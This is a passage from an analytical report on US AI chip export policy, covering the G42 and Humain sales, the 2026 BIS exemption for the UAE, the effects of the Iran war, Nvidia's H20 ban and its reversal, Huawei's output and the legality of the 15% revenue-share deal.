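Commerce announced those direct sales on November 19, 2025. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". A GB300 is an Nvidia system that combines B300 processors with a general-purpose processor. If Commerce counted one B300 for each GB300, each company could buy chips totaling about 2.1 billion TPP, or 2.7 times the diffusion rule's default country cap. The limit of 35,000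 chips would be only about a third of the 100,000 that G42 would have received each year under the reported draft.

Delivery took about another six months. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, announced in May 2026 that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived and more were on the way, according to Lokmat Times' *UAE-US AI partnership sets 'global benchmark' for secure tech cooperation*. The embassy repeats the announcement in *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* but does not give a quantity.

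At the March 2026 working group meeting, American officials called their commitments "ironclad". These included continued access to American AI chips as long as the UAE could show that it met the security requirements. The two sides also discussed how to make licensing more predictable.

### Chips without a license

BIS removed the need for many of those licenses on July 10, 2026. Its rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), still requires licenses for advanced chips going to the UAE but exempts a list of buyers.

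| Buyers | Limits on the exemption |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Ends on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No end date |

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. BIS says in the preamble that G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by April 2027 or apply to keep their status. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that the rule does not define what becoming a U.S. company means. BIS also said it would look favorably on applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, though MGX's suppliers still need licenses.

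Agencies no longer jointly review individual sales to the listed buyers, because there are no applications to review. The rule doesn't limit the number of chips or include data center security standards like those in the diffusion rule. BIS kept its controls on forbidden uses and users, so a supplier still needs a license if it knows, for example, that the chips will be used for a prohibited military purpose.

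Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary consults the secretary of state and the national security adviser and decides within 30 days. The procedure does not mention the Defense or Energy departments, which take part in ordinary license reviews.

The Bureau of Industry and Security explained its decision in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), citing the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran, and its commitment to preventing the diversion of American technology. The bureau also noted that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investment in American data centers. Saudi Arabia has not received the same treatment, although Morgan Lewis expects the rule to serve as a template if Washington extends it to other Gulf partners.

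### What was running by late 2026

The first part of the Abu Dhabi campus to open will be 200 MW of Stargate UAE, the 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), an IT Business Net article dated November 17, 2026, still described the 200 MW as due to go live that year. The UAE embassy gives 500 MW for 2026, but Al Otaiba himself spoke of 200 MW in both May 2025 and May 2026.

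The 200 MW first phase could power roughly 65,000 to 100,000 chips. The higher figure is based on an estimate by Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in The National (2025) that the full 5 GW could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200s, or one for every 2 kilowatts. The lower figure assumes about 3 kilowatts per chip, as in Humain's recent plans. G42's authorization for 35,000 GB300s would therefore not have filled the first phase, and the remaining chips would have had to come through American operators, further licenses or the July exemption.

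AMD, Cisco and Humain announced at the end of August 2026 that Humain systems in Saudi Arabia based on AMD's MI355X chip were serving customers in the kingdom and abroad, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October, Humain and Nvidia planned an expansion of up to 84 MW, with about 27,000 chips. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that Blackwell deployments were to begin in the last quarter of 2026, followed in 2027 by Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. An unnamed American customer is to use 50 MW of the new capacity, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

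Other Saudi projects were at an earlier stage. According to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026), Humain was still seeking a builder for a 100 MW data center in Riyadh in October. In November it signed two loan agreements with the kingdom's National Infrastructure Fund for up to $667 million. The smaller loan pays for about 25 MW of chips, and the larger one for substations and power lines that could eventually serve 1 GW. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) suggests that what Saudi Arabia lacks is timely power connections. If so, faster export licensing alone would not bring Humain close to 600,000 chips.

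### The Iran war

The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, made the location of these data centers a separate security problem. After American and Israeli airstrikes, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Attacks in March damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that identified Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed its supposed location on a map. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

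Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Four of them said the single campus would probably become a network of data centers around the country. Officials were considering air defenses and underground construction, and might put the most sensitive facilities, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. The first phase was to continue at the original site with added protection.

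G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details against security standards. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and timing. Spreading the project across more sites would make it harder for an attacker to destroy all of it, but inspectors would also have more sites to check.

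The war seems to have had less effect on Saudi plans. Humain said in September that its program for more than 6 GW was on schedule, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. That is the company's own assessment, and only a small part of the 6 GW was under construction or in operation at the time.

### The security conditions and how officials check them

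When Trump visited Abu Dhabi, the security terms were still general. The governments promised to prevent diversion and work together on "know your customer" checks, in which a cloud company verifies who is renting its computers and why. Bloomberg's sources did not know whether the administration would stop Chinese companies from training AI models in the UAE.

Two weeks later, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025) described a "Regulated Technology Environment" for Emirati organizations that acquire controlled American technology. The statement listed physical and cybersecurity rules, regular audits, third-party validation and oversight by both governments. By March 2026 G42 was operating this system, and American officials accepted it as a "gold-standard" framework.

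Part of the arrangement with the UAE is older than the Trump deal. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the companies adopted an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they had developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments. According to the UAE embassy, the agreement sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI.

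G42 is also testing a "common operating picture", a monitoring system that would give American partners a live view of how G42 uses American chips. The embassy says the system tracks every workload cryptographically and verifies that only authorized organizations have access. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, welcomed it as a way to give American policymakers "total transparency", but he also called it voluntary. In March 2026 the two governments said that G42 and its partners were still exploring it.

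Such monitoring would be good at revealing missing chips or unauthorized accounts. It would help less against a Chinese company that rented computing power through a front company in a third country, because the account would look legitimate. Catching the Chinese company depends on the customer checks and on whether the cloud provider finds out who really owns the front company.

The terms for G42's and Humain's November 2025 purchases are harder to assess because Commerce's statement does not list the requirements or the penalties for missing them. Commerce said BIS would monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis", and that it was still discussing the requirements with the companies. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods.

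Separate American rules restrict Chinese users. The license requirement for companies headquartered in China also applies at sites in the Gulf, and a BIS rule of November 2026 added a control on large-scale remote use. BIS considers applications under the new rule case by case, so the rule limits Chinese use without banning it.

### The arguments over selling to the Gulf

The administration's main argument is that the United States gains influence when other countries build their AI industries on American technology. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote after meeting Sheikh Tahnoon in May 2025 that American companies had the best technology but were "no longer the only game in town", and that the country with the fastest-growing network of partners would win. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington research organization, argued in *Foreign Policy* that Gulf data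 centers aligned with American companies would help the United States compete with Chinese technology across the Middle East, Africa and South Asia.

This argument depends on what the Gulf states would have done without a deal. If Huawei could have supplied them with large numbers of good chips, refusing to sell would have given China a market. Otherwise, Washington might have held out for stricter terms. BIS had also made buying Chinese chips less attractive with its warning about Huawei's Ascend chips two days before the Abu Dhabi ceremony.

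Supporters can point out that, according to Reuters, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology. Al Otaiba has since said that the UAE is "not hedging" between suppliers. Such a promise is worth more than an ordinary sale, as long as Washington can tell whether the UAE is keeping it.

The Gulf also has money and energy. Brett McGurk, who coordinated Middle East policy on Biden's National Security Council, said he did not see how the United States could win the AI race without partners that have both and are willing to invest in American projects. McGurk was an adviser to Cisco, a partner in Stargate UAE, when he made the remark, but his support shows that the deals have backers outside the Trump administration.

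It is unclear how much the partnership adds. Matching investments increase American computing capacity only if they pay for data centers that other investors would not have built. Energy in the Gulf is also limited. At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The UAE plans to supply the campus with nuclear, solar and gas power.

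Most opposition has concerned China. The United States extended its chip controls to the UAE in 2023 because officials feared that China could obtain chips through intermediaries. G42 had worked with Huawei and agreed to divest from it before partnering with Microsoft, but Bloomberg reported that some Pentagon officials doubted G42 would cut its Chinese ties completely. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, wrote in May 2025 that deals like this need "scrutiny and verifiable guardrails" before they go ahead. Critics have also questioned Emirati investments in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company.

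G42 responds by pointing to its record since then. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the company had spent more than two years showing its American partners that they could trust it. Lutnick responded that American companies would operate the data centers. That is reassuring for the four-fifths of the chips that the draft set aside for American companies, but less so for chips that G42 buys and runs itself. The safeguards on those chips depend on audits, G42's own monitoring and the willingness of American officials to act on the findings. BIS will let the company's exemption expire in April 2027, which gives those officials a chance to reconsider.

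Some critics object to placing so much computing power abroad, regardless of who runs it. Reuters calculated that if all the proposed Gulf deals went ahead, the region would become a third center of AI computing after the United States and China. The diffusion rule had addressed this objection by limiting what share of their computing power American companies with worldwide approval could place abroad. Some US officials also questioned whether advanced AI belonged in states with poor human rights records, according to Bloomberg.

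In the May 2025 agreement, the UAE instead promises that Emirati-backed capacity in the United States will at least equal capacity in the UAE. If the UAE keeps that promise, the campus cannot grow without some growth in America. But the promise does not limit the share of an American company's computing power that ends up in Abu Dhabi, and if a company lost a data center there in a war, a matching one in Texas would not quickly replace it.

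## Why was the H20 banned from China in April 2025 and allowed again in July?

A month before Trump toured the Gulf, his administration stopped sales of the H20, a much weaker Nvidia chip, to China. It told Nvidia on April 9, 2025, that exporting the chip now required a license, citing the risk that Chinese buyers would use it in supercomputers. In July the administration promised to grant those licenses. Officials said that American sales would keep Huawei from taking over the Chinese market, and that the H20 had been part of a bargain over rare earth magnets. Nvidia then sold very few H20s because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying them.

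### The notice of April 9

Nvidia had been selling the H20 in China for more than a year with the Biden administration's approval, and in early April 2025 the sales seemed likely to continue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner with Trump that reportedly cost $1 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to resume H20 sales in China*. NPR then reported that the government had paused its long-planned restrictions on the chip. A week later, Feng (2025) reported in *Nvidia discloses that U.S. will limit sales of advanced chips to China* that the government had gone ahead with them anyway.

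According to an Nvidia securities filing, the notice required a license to send the H20 to China or any other arms-embargoed country, or to a company headquartered in one. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of the link between chips), or a combination of the two. On April 14 the government told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia announced the same day that it and its partners planned to build up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States.

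The government imposed the license requirement by notifying companies directly, without publishing a rule. AMD disclosed that its MI308, another chip designed for China, also needed a license. A Commerce Department spokesman said only that the department was acting on the president's directive to protect "national and economic security".

The supercomputer risk that the government cited to Nvidia relates to an older control. Since October 2022, companies have needed a license to supply many American goods for a Chinese supercomputer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines this as a system that can perform 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations a second, or 100 quadrillion at 64 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of a large hall. An H20 performs about 44 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so the number of chips needed to reach the threshold is:

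200,000 trillion ÷ 44 trillion ≈ 4,500 H20s

Chinese technology companies were buying far more than that. A policy group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters story, argued that Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely in breach" of the supercomputer control. It alleged the same about the computer DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. The group did not prove either breach, but a chip that complied with the 2023 limits could still worry officials because the limits apply to each chip, and a buyer can connect thousands of them.

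### What the ban cost Nvidia

Nvidia warned on April 15 that it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock it could no longer sell and supplies it had promised to buy. Nvidia (2025) reported in its May results that the charge was $4.5 billion, because it could reuse some of the materials. The company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter before the notice arrived. It could not ship another $2.5 billion of orders, and the government had given it no grace period to sell its stock, according to *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*.

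Nvidia projected a further $8 billion in lost revenue for the following quarter, Converge Digest reported. Its total sales still grew quickly because of demand elsewhere. But revenue from customers with headquarters in China, including Hong Kong, fell from about $9.7 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $4.0 billion in the next quarter, according to the quarterly report that Nvidia (2026) filed in August 2026.

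According to AlphaStreet, Nvidia had sold about $650 million worth of H20s to an unrestricted customer outside China by the end of July, which allowed it to reverse $180 million of the earlier charge. In May, Nvidia had said the chip had no market outside China.

### Rare earths and the trade talks

The ban came during an escalating trade war. On April 2, Trump announced large tariffs on most countries. Two days later, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earth elements and for magnets made with them. Car makers, defense companies and electronics firms rely on these magnets, and China makes most of the world's supply. On April 9, the day Nvidia received the notice, Trump raised his new tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%.

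Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side when the United States and China met in Geneva in May. The two governments agreed to cut their tariffs for 90 days, and China agreed to suspend some of its countermeasures. Washington soon accused Beijing of holding back rare earth licenses and responded with new export restrictions, including the license requirement for chip-design software.

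After a call between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the negotiators met again in London on June 9 and 10. They agreed on a framework under which China would approve rare earth exports and the United States would remove some restrictions. The Commerce Department withdrew the license requirement for chip-design software in early July. Nvidia received the assurance less than two weeks later.

### The assurance in July

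Huang met Trump at the White House on July 10, then flew to Beijing. Nvidia said in a July 14 statement that it was filing applications to sell the H20 again and that the government had "assured" it of approval. Fortune (2025) reported that Huang repeated the news on CGTN, a Chinese state television network. If Nvidia's description is accurate, the government promised approval before the reviewing departments had finished examining the applications.

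BIS did not begin granting the licenses until August, after Huang met Trump again on August 6 and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the proceeds. The licenses named particular customers in China, and the April license requirement remained in force.

### How officials explained the two decisions

In April, the government objected to what the H20 could do in a large system, but by July officials were emphasizing how far it lagged behind Nvidia's other products. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC on July 15 that the United States did not sell China its best chips or its second best, "not even our third best". In August, Trump called the H20 "obsolete".

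Lutnick also said the United States should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and software they build on. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, told Bloomberg that selling a less capable chip could deny Huawei a "giant market share" in China, which it might use to grow and compete abroad.

| Time | Explanation | What it implies about the H20 |
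|---|---|---|
| April | Buyers could use or divert it to a Chinese supercomputer | Dangerous in large numbers |
| July | It is several steps below Nvidia's best chip | Too weak to matter much |
| July | It would keep developers on American technology and take sales from Huawei | Good enough for Chinese companies to want |
| July | It was part of the trade deal with the magnets | Valuable enough to exchange |

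Some of these explanations are compatible. A chip can be weaker than Nvidia's best and still better than what Chinese buyers can get at home. The administration could also have reconsidered the same facts and decided that the supercomputer risk was real but smaller than the danger of strengthening Huawei.

The claim that the chip was obsolete fits less well with the officials' other reasons, because an obsolete product would neither keep Chinese developers loyal nor serve as a useful concession. The officials also did not explain what had happened to the supercomputer risk, even though the H20 had the same memory and interconnect bandwidth in July as in April. License conditions could have reduced the risk by limiting who received the chips and how many they could connect, but the administration published no such conditions when it announced the reversal.

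The argument about Huawei also predated July. Huawei had been selling AI chips in China for years, and Huang had long warned that export controls would help it. In June, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Congress an estimate of Huawei's production that made the company look less able to replace Nvidia. The public explanations suggest that the reversal came more from a change in the administration's priorities than from new information about the chip.

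### Was the reversal a trade concession?

Two cabinet members linked the H20 to the trade negotiations they had taken part in. Lutnick told Reuters in July that "we put that in the trade deal with the magnets." Bessent told Bloomberg Television that the H20 controls had been a "negotiating chip" in Geneva and London, and described them as part of a "mosaic" in which each side had things the other wanted.

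A month earlier, however, Bessent had told Congress that there was no "quid pro quo" of chips for rare earths. In July, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry also presented the decision as an American initiative. Sacks and Huang defended the sales on commercial and strategic grounds that would apply even without trade talks.

Bessent's two statements may be consistent if the administration settled the matter between June and mid-July, or if he was rejecting a direct exchange in June and describing a looser package in July. But Lutnick's remark is hard to interpret unless the chip and the magnets were linked. He had little reason to invent that link, which was politically awkward because American officials had traditionally insisted that export controls served national security and were not negotiable.

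The sequence of events also supports him. In late July the Financial Times reported that officials had told BIS to avoid tough export measures against China while Trump sought a trade agreement and a meeting with Xi. This is evidence of a broader policy of restraint, which would make a concession on the H20 more plausible.

The trade talks explain the original ban less well than they explain its reversal. Officials had planned restrictions before the April tariffs and before China limited its rare earth exports. They may have adopted the ban for security reasons and later found it useful in the talks. Neither government has published a text that lists the H20 or shows what China gave in return, so the size of the concession remains unknown. The reversal was probably in part a trade concession, made easier because some officials already believed that selling the chip was good policy.

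### Why a weak chip can run models well

Officials could describe the H20 as both dangerous and outdated because it combines low processing power with high memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth matters most when a language model is answering a question.

Such a model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each new token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights, stores each in one byte, and fits on a single H20. It needs about two operations per weight for every token, so the time required is:

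Reading the weights: 70 GB ÷ 4,000 GB per second = 17.5 milliseconds

Calculating: 140 billion operations ÷ 296 trillion per second ≈ 0.5 milliseconds

The processor is idle most of the time while data is read from memory. An H200 would cut the reading time to about 14.6 milliseconds, making it only 20% faster than the H20. The H20 would even be about 19% faster than a standard H100, which has a memory bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes a second.

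A company can use more of a chip's processing power by answering many people at once, because the chip then reads the weights once for the whole batch. On these simplified figures, the H20 reaches the limit of its processing power at about 37 simultaneous users and the H200 at about 206. With more users than that, the H200 can produce almost seven times as many tokens a second as the H20. In practice the difference is often smaller, because the chip must also read a separate record of each user's conversation, which takes up much of the memory and bandwidth when conversations are long.

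Training is different because the system processes large numbers of tokens together. It can reuse the weights many times after reading them, so calculation takes most of the time. A developer would need nearly seven H20s to match the raw processing power of one H200, and would use more electricity and space. But the H20's link between chips runs at 900 gigabytes a second, as fast as the H100's, which makes it easier to combine many H20s.

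Inference has also become more important to developing models. "Reasoning" models write long chains of intermediate steps before answering. A common training method has a model generate many attempts at a problem and rewards the successful ones. A company could use H20s to generate the attempts and stronger chips to update the weights. The officials who called the H20 weak were right about conventional training, but processing power alone is a poor measure of the chip's value.

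### The case for selling

Supporters of sales argue that if Chinese developers keep using Nvidia products, they will continue to improve American software and train engineers who know it. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's system for using its chips, and moving a program to Huawei's chips takes time and can introduce errors. In the supporters' view, losing access to Nvidia products would give Chinese developers a strong reason to make Huawei's software work, and companies in other countries could later adopt it.

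Huang has warned for years that controls encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out, Fortune reported in August 2025. On its earnings call that month, Nvidia said American technology could become the world standard if the United States competed globally. It also asked for permission to sell Blackwell chips to China.

The other part of the argument is that Tencent's spending can help pay for American research if it goes to Nvidia instead of helping a competitor, Huawei. According to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, and acknowledged that Chinese competitors had since become "giants".

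Nvidia benefits from this policy, but that doesn't make the argument for it wrong, and DeepSeek's experience provides some support. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips and had gone back to Nvidia's for training, while using Huawei's for inference. The failure shows that American software still had an advantage worth protecting, and it shows how much DeepSeek needed American hardware.

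### The case against selling

Critics reply that computing power is what Chinese AI companies most lack. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, and had never been money. Twenty former officials and security experts wrote to Lutnick in late July 2025, calling the decision to resume sales a "strategic misstep". The signatories, who included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, stressed the H20's strength at inference.

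The critics also doubt that H20 sales would take much revenue from Huawei. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, a Chinese company that buys an H20 adds to the country's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. Supporters would have a stronger case if Huawei had unsold chips or could quickly expand production, but American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment make expansion harder, however much Huawei earns.

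High-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that give AI processors their bandwidth, is a particular constraint because Chinese companies have struggled to make it in quantity. The United States restricted sales of separate stacks to China in December 2024. Each H20 contains 96 GB of this memory, so Chinese buyers of the H20 also got a component they could not freely import on its own. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Beijing wanted Washington to relax the memory controls as part of a trade deal, which suggests that Chinese officials considered the shortage important.

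The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia sold about one million H20s in 2024. That many H20s would provide the processing power of about 150,000 H200s and the memory bandwidth of about 830,000. Critics of the July decision were mainly worried about the memory bandwidth.

Both sides can accept that controls slow China now and encourage it to build alternatives. They disagree about which effect is larger and how long each lasts. A temporary shortage matters a lot to someone who expects the next few years of AI development to be decisive, while someone who expects a long commercial competition will give more weight to Huawei's growth. The answer also depends on the Chinese government, because Nvidia can only keep Chinese developers on its chips if the government lets them buy enough.

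### How many chips can China make?

Estimates of Chinese AI chip production vary partly because they cover different chips and years. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026.

Huawei's AI chip shipments in China rose 86% in a year to 572,000 in the first half of 2026, according to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investor's summary of a report by the research company IDC. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reported that this gave Huawei 28% of the market for data center AI chips, against Nvidia's 34%.

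| Estimate | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| At most 200,000 (Kessler) | 2025 | Ascend production capacity |
| About 308,000 (from IDC's growth rate) | First half of 2025 | Huawei shipments |
| About 600,000 (Bloomberg) | 2026 | Planned Ascend 910C production |
| 572,000 (IDC) | First half of 2026 | Huawei shipments |

IDC's figures imply that Huawei shipped more chips in six months of 2025 than Kessler thought it could make all year. Kessler's estimate may have been too low, but the two could both be right. In addition to newly made chips, Huawei could ship a stockpile that TSMC had made for an intermediary before discovering that the chips were going to Huawei. IDC may also have counted less powerful chips.

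Shipments also say little about computing power. A 910C has a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 12,000. If all the chips that Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026 had been that powerful, their total would have been:

572,000 × 12,000 ≈ 6.9 billion TPP, or about 430,000 H200s

At that pace, Huawei would ship about 14 billion TPP in a year. The draft agreement with the UAE would have provided more, since 500,000 B300s a year come to about 20 billion TPP even when measured at 8 bits instead of 4.

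In a December 2025 analysis, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations projected that Huawei would produce about 5% as much total AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. He expected the gap to grow even as Huawei made more chips, because Nvidia's production and performance were rising faster. The forecast leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, such as Cambricon and the chip units of Alibaba and Baidu, so it understates China's total output.

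Huawei can partly make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910Cs. SemiAnalysis calculated in April 2025 that it had nearly twice the processing power of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system but used about four times as much electricity. China has plenty of electricity, but its chips are scarce and each CloudMatrix needs several times as many as Nvidia's system, so the design can give one customer a powerful computer but doesn't solve the national shortage.

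### Beijing's response

The Chinese government's public reaction to the July reversal was cool. On July 31, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including a possible "backdoor" for tracking the chips or turning them off remotely. American lawmakers had proposed requiring exported chips to verify their location, which gave Beijing a reason to raise the issue. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and the regulator published no evidence that the H20 had either.

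Bloomberg reported in August that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. According to the Financial Times, Lutnick's comment about addicting Chinese developers had offended senior leaders, and regulators discouraged purchases in response. The insult may have affected the timing, but Beijing had stronger reasons to act. It wanted Chinese companies to support domestic chipmakers, and Washington had just shown that it could cut off Nvidia's products without warning.

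Nvidia asked some suppliers to stop work on the H20 later that month. In September, China's antitrust regulator announced a preliminary finding against the company over its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment. According to Nvidia, the regulator found that the company had discriminated unfairly against Chinese customers by offering them degraded products to comply with US export controls.

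Sales fell far short of Nvidia's hopes. In August, the company had said it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the quarter to October if the political problems eased.

| Period | H20 sales to China |
|---|---|
| February to April 9, 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| Quarter to July 2025 | None |
| Quarter to October 2025 | About $50 million |
| Total under the new licenses, by February 2026 | About $60 million |

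The October figure comes from *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*, and the total comes from Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. Colette Kress, the company's finance chief, said in November 2025 that large orders "never materialized", according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)*. She blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. In later filings, Nvidia put more emphasis on politics, attributing the lack of H20 sales to Chinese government restrictions.

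Reuters reported in September 2025 that Alibaba, ByteDance and other Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips, even though Beijing discouraged buying them. Beijing's willingness to refuse the chips weakens the American argument that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent, since Beijing could limit that dependence whenever it chose. It also complicates the critics' case, because if computing power was China's main shortage, its leaders were either prepared to prolong the shortage to build up their own industry or believed they could get better chips by waiting.

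The same obstacle affected the stronger H200, which Washington approved later. In August 2026 Nvidia described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's market for data center computing. This is hard to reconcile with IDC's estimate that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips there in the first half of the year, down 44%, as reported in China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). IDC may have counted workstation or gaming processors, which Nvidia could still sell without a license. Nvidia assumes no revenue from data center computing chips in China in its forecast for the quarter to January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

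## Was it legal to take a share of Nvidia's China revenue?

The August 2025 deal, in which Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China, was probably unlawful. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) bans fees in connection with license applications. The Constitution also bans taxes on exports, though that ban may not cover chips shipped directly from Asia to China. No court ruling on the deal is known, and the companies best placed to sue wanted the licenses. The administration turned a promised 25% share of H200 sales into an import tariff, which has a firmer legal basis. The 15% share would have raised only about $9 million from Nvidia by February 2026, because the company sold so few H20s.

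### The deal of August 2025

The Commerce Department began issuing H20 licenses on August 8. Lowenkron and Sasso (2025), in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*, reported that to secure their licenses, Nvidia had agreed to pay 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and AMD 15% of its revenue from MI308 sales there.

Trump confirmed the deal on August 11. He said that when Jensen Huang asked for permission to sell the H20, he told Huang that Nvidia should "pay us as a country something, because I'm giving you a release", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*. Trump said he first asked for 20%, and Huang negotiated him down to 15%.

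A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) official told Export Compliance Daily that the licenses did not make the payment a condition. No regulation required it either. In an August securities filing quoted by Capital Brief, Nvidia said only that US officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15%. The obligation therefore rested on an understanding between the president and the companies.

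The administration did not identify a law that authorized the payments. Some career employees at BIS, including lawyers, learned of the deal from the news. On August 12, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that the Commerce Department was still working out the deal's legality and mechanics.

### ECRA's ban on fees

Under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the government may not charge a fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an application for an export license. Whether this ban covers the 15% share of Nvidia's revenue depends on how broadly a court would read those words.

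On a narrow reading, Congress banned only charges for handling an application, such as a $500 filing fee. Nvidia would owe its 15% later, when it sold chips, so a company that received a license but sold nothing would owe nothing. It also helps the government that the licenses don't include the payment, because it could describe the payment as a separate agreement.

The broader reading fits the words "in connection with" better. A promise to approve an application in return for money affects how the government considers it, even if the money arrives months later. Trump said he asked for payment because he was releasing Nvidia from the export restrictions, which would be useful evidence for this argument. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing at Commerce under Biden, told Export Compliance Daily that the legal authority was "murky", even if the payments were side deals outside the licensing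 process.

If the payment really was separate from licensing, the government needs some other legal authority to collect the money, and ECRA does not provide it. The act lets the government attach conditions to licenses, but only for the purposes Congress listed, such as protecting national security. Limiting who can use an H20 serves such a purpose, but a payment to the Treasury does not, because it doesn't change what the chip can do in a Chinese data center.

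### The ban on export taxes

The Constitution's Export Clause reads: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Southern delegates to the Constitutional Convention of 1787 feared that a northern majority in Congress would tax southern exports such as tobacco and rice. The Supreme Court has enforced the clause strictly, most recently in two decisions from the 1990s.

*United States v. International Business Machines Corp.* (1996) concerned a federal tax on insurance premiums paid to foreign insurers. IBM sought a refund of the tax it had paid on insurance for goods it was shipping abroad. The government argued that the tax was permissible because it treated exports no worse than other goods. The Court ruled for IBM by six votes to two, holding that the Export Clause forbids even a nondiscriminatory tax on goods in export transit. A charge aimed specifically at exports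 is harder to defend than the tax IBM paid.

The government can still charge exporters for services, but a valid fee must roughly match the service. The Court explained this in *Pace v. Burgess* (1876), when it upheld a charge for stamps on tobacco packages meant for export. The price of those stamps did not depend on the value of the tobacco. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Court considered a charge that Congress had imposed on shippers to maintain harbors, set at 0.125% of the value of their cargo. The government called it a user fee, but the Court unanimously held that it was a tax, because the value of a cargo is a poor measure of how much a ship uses a harbor.

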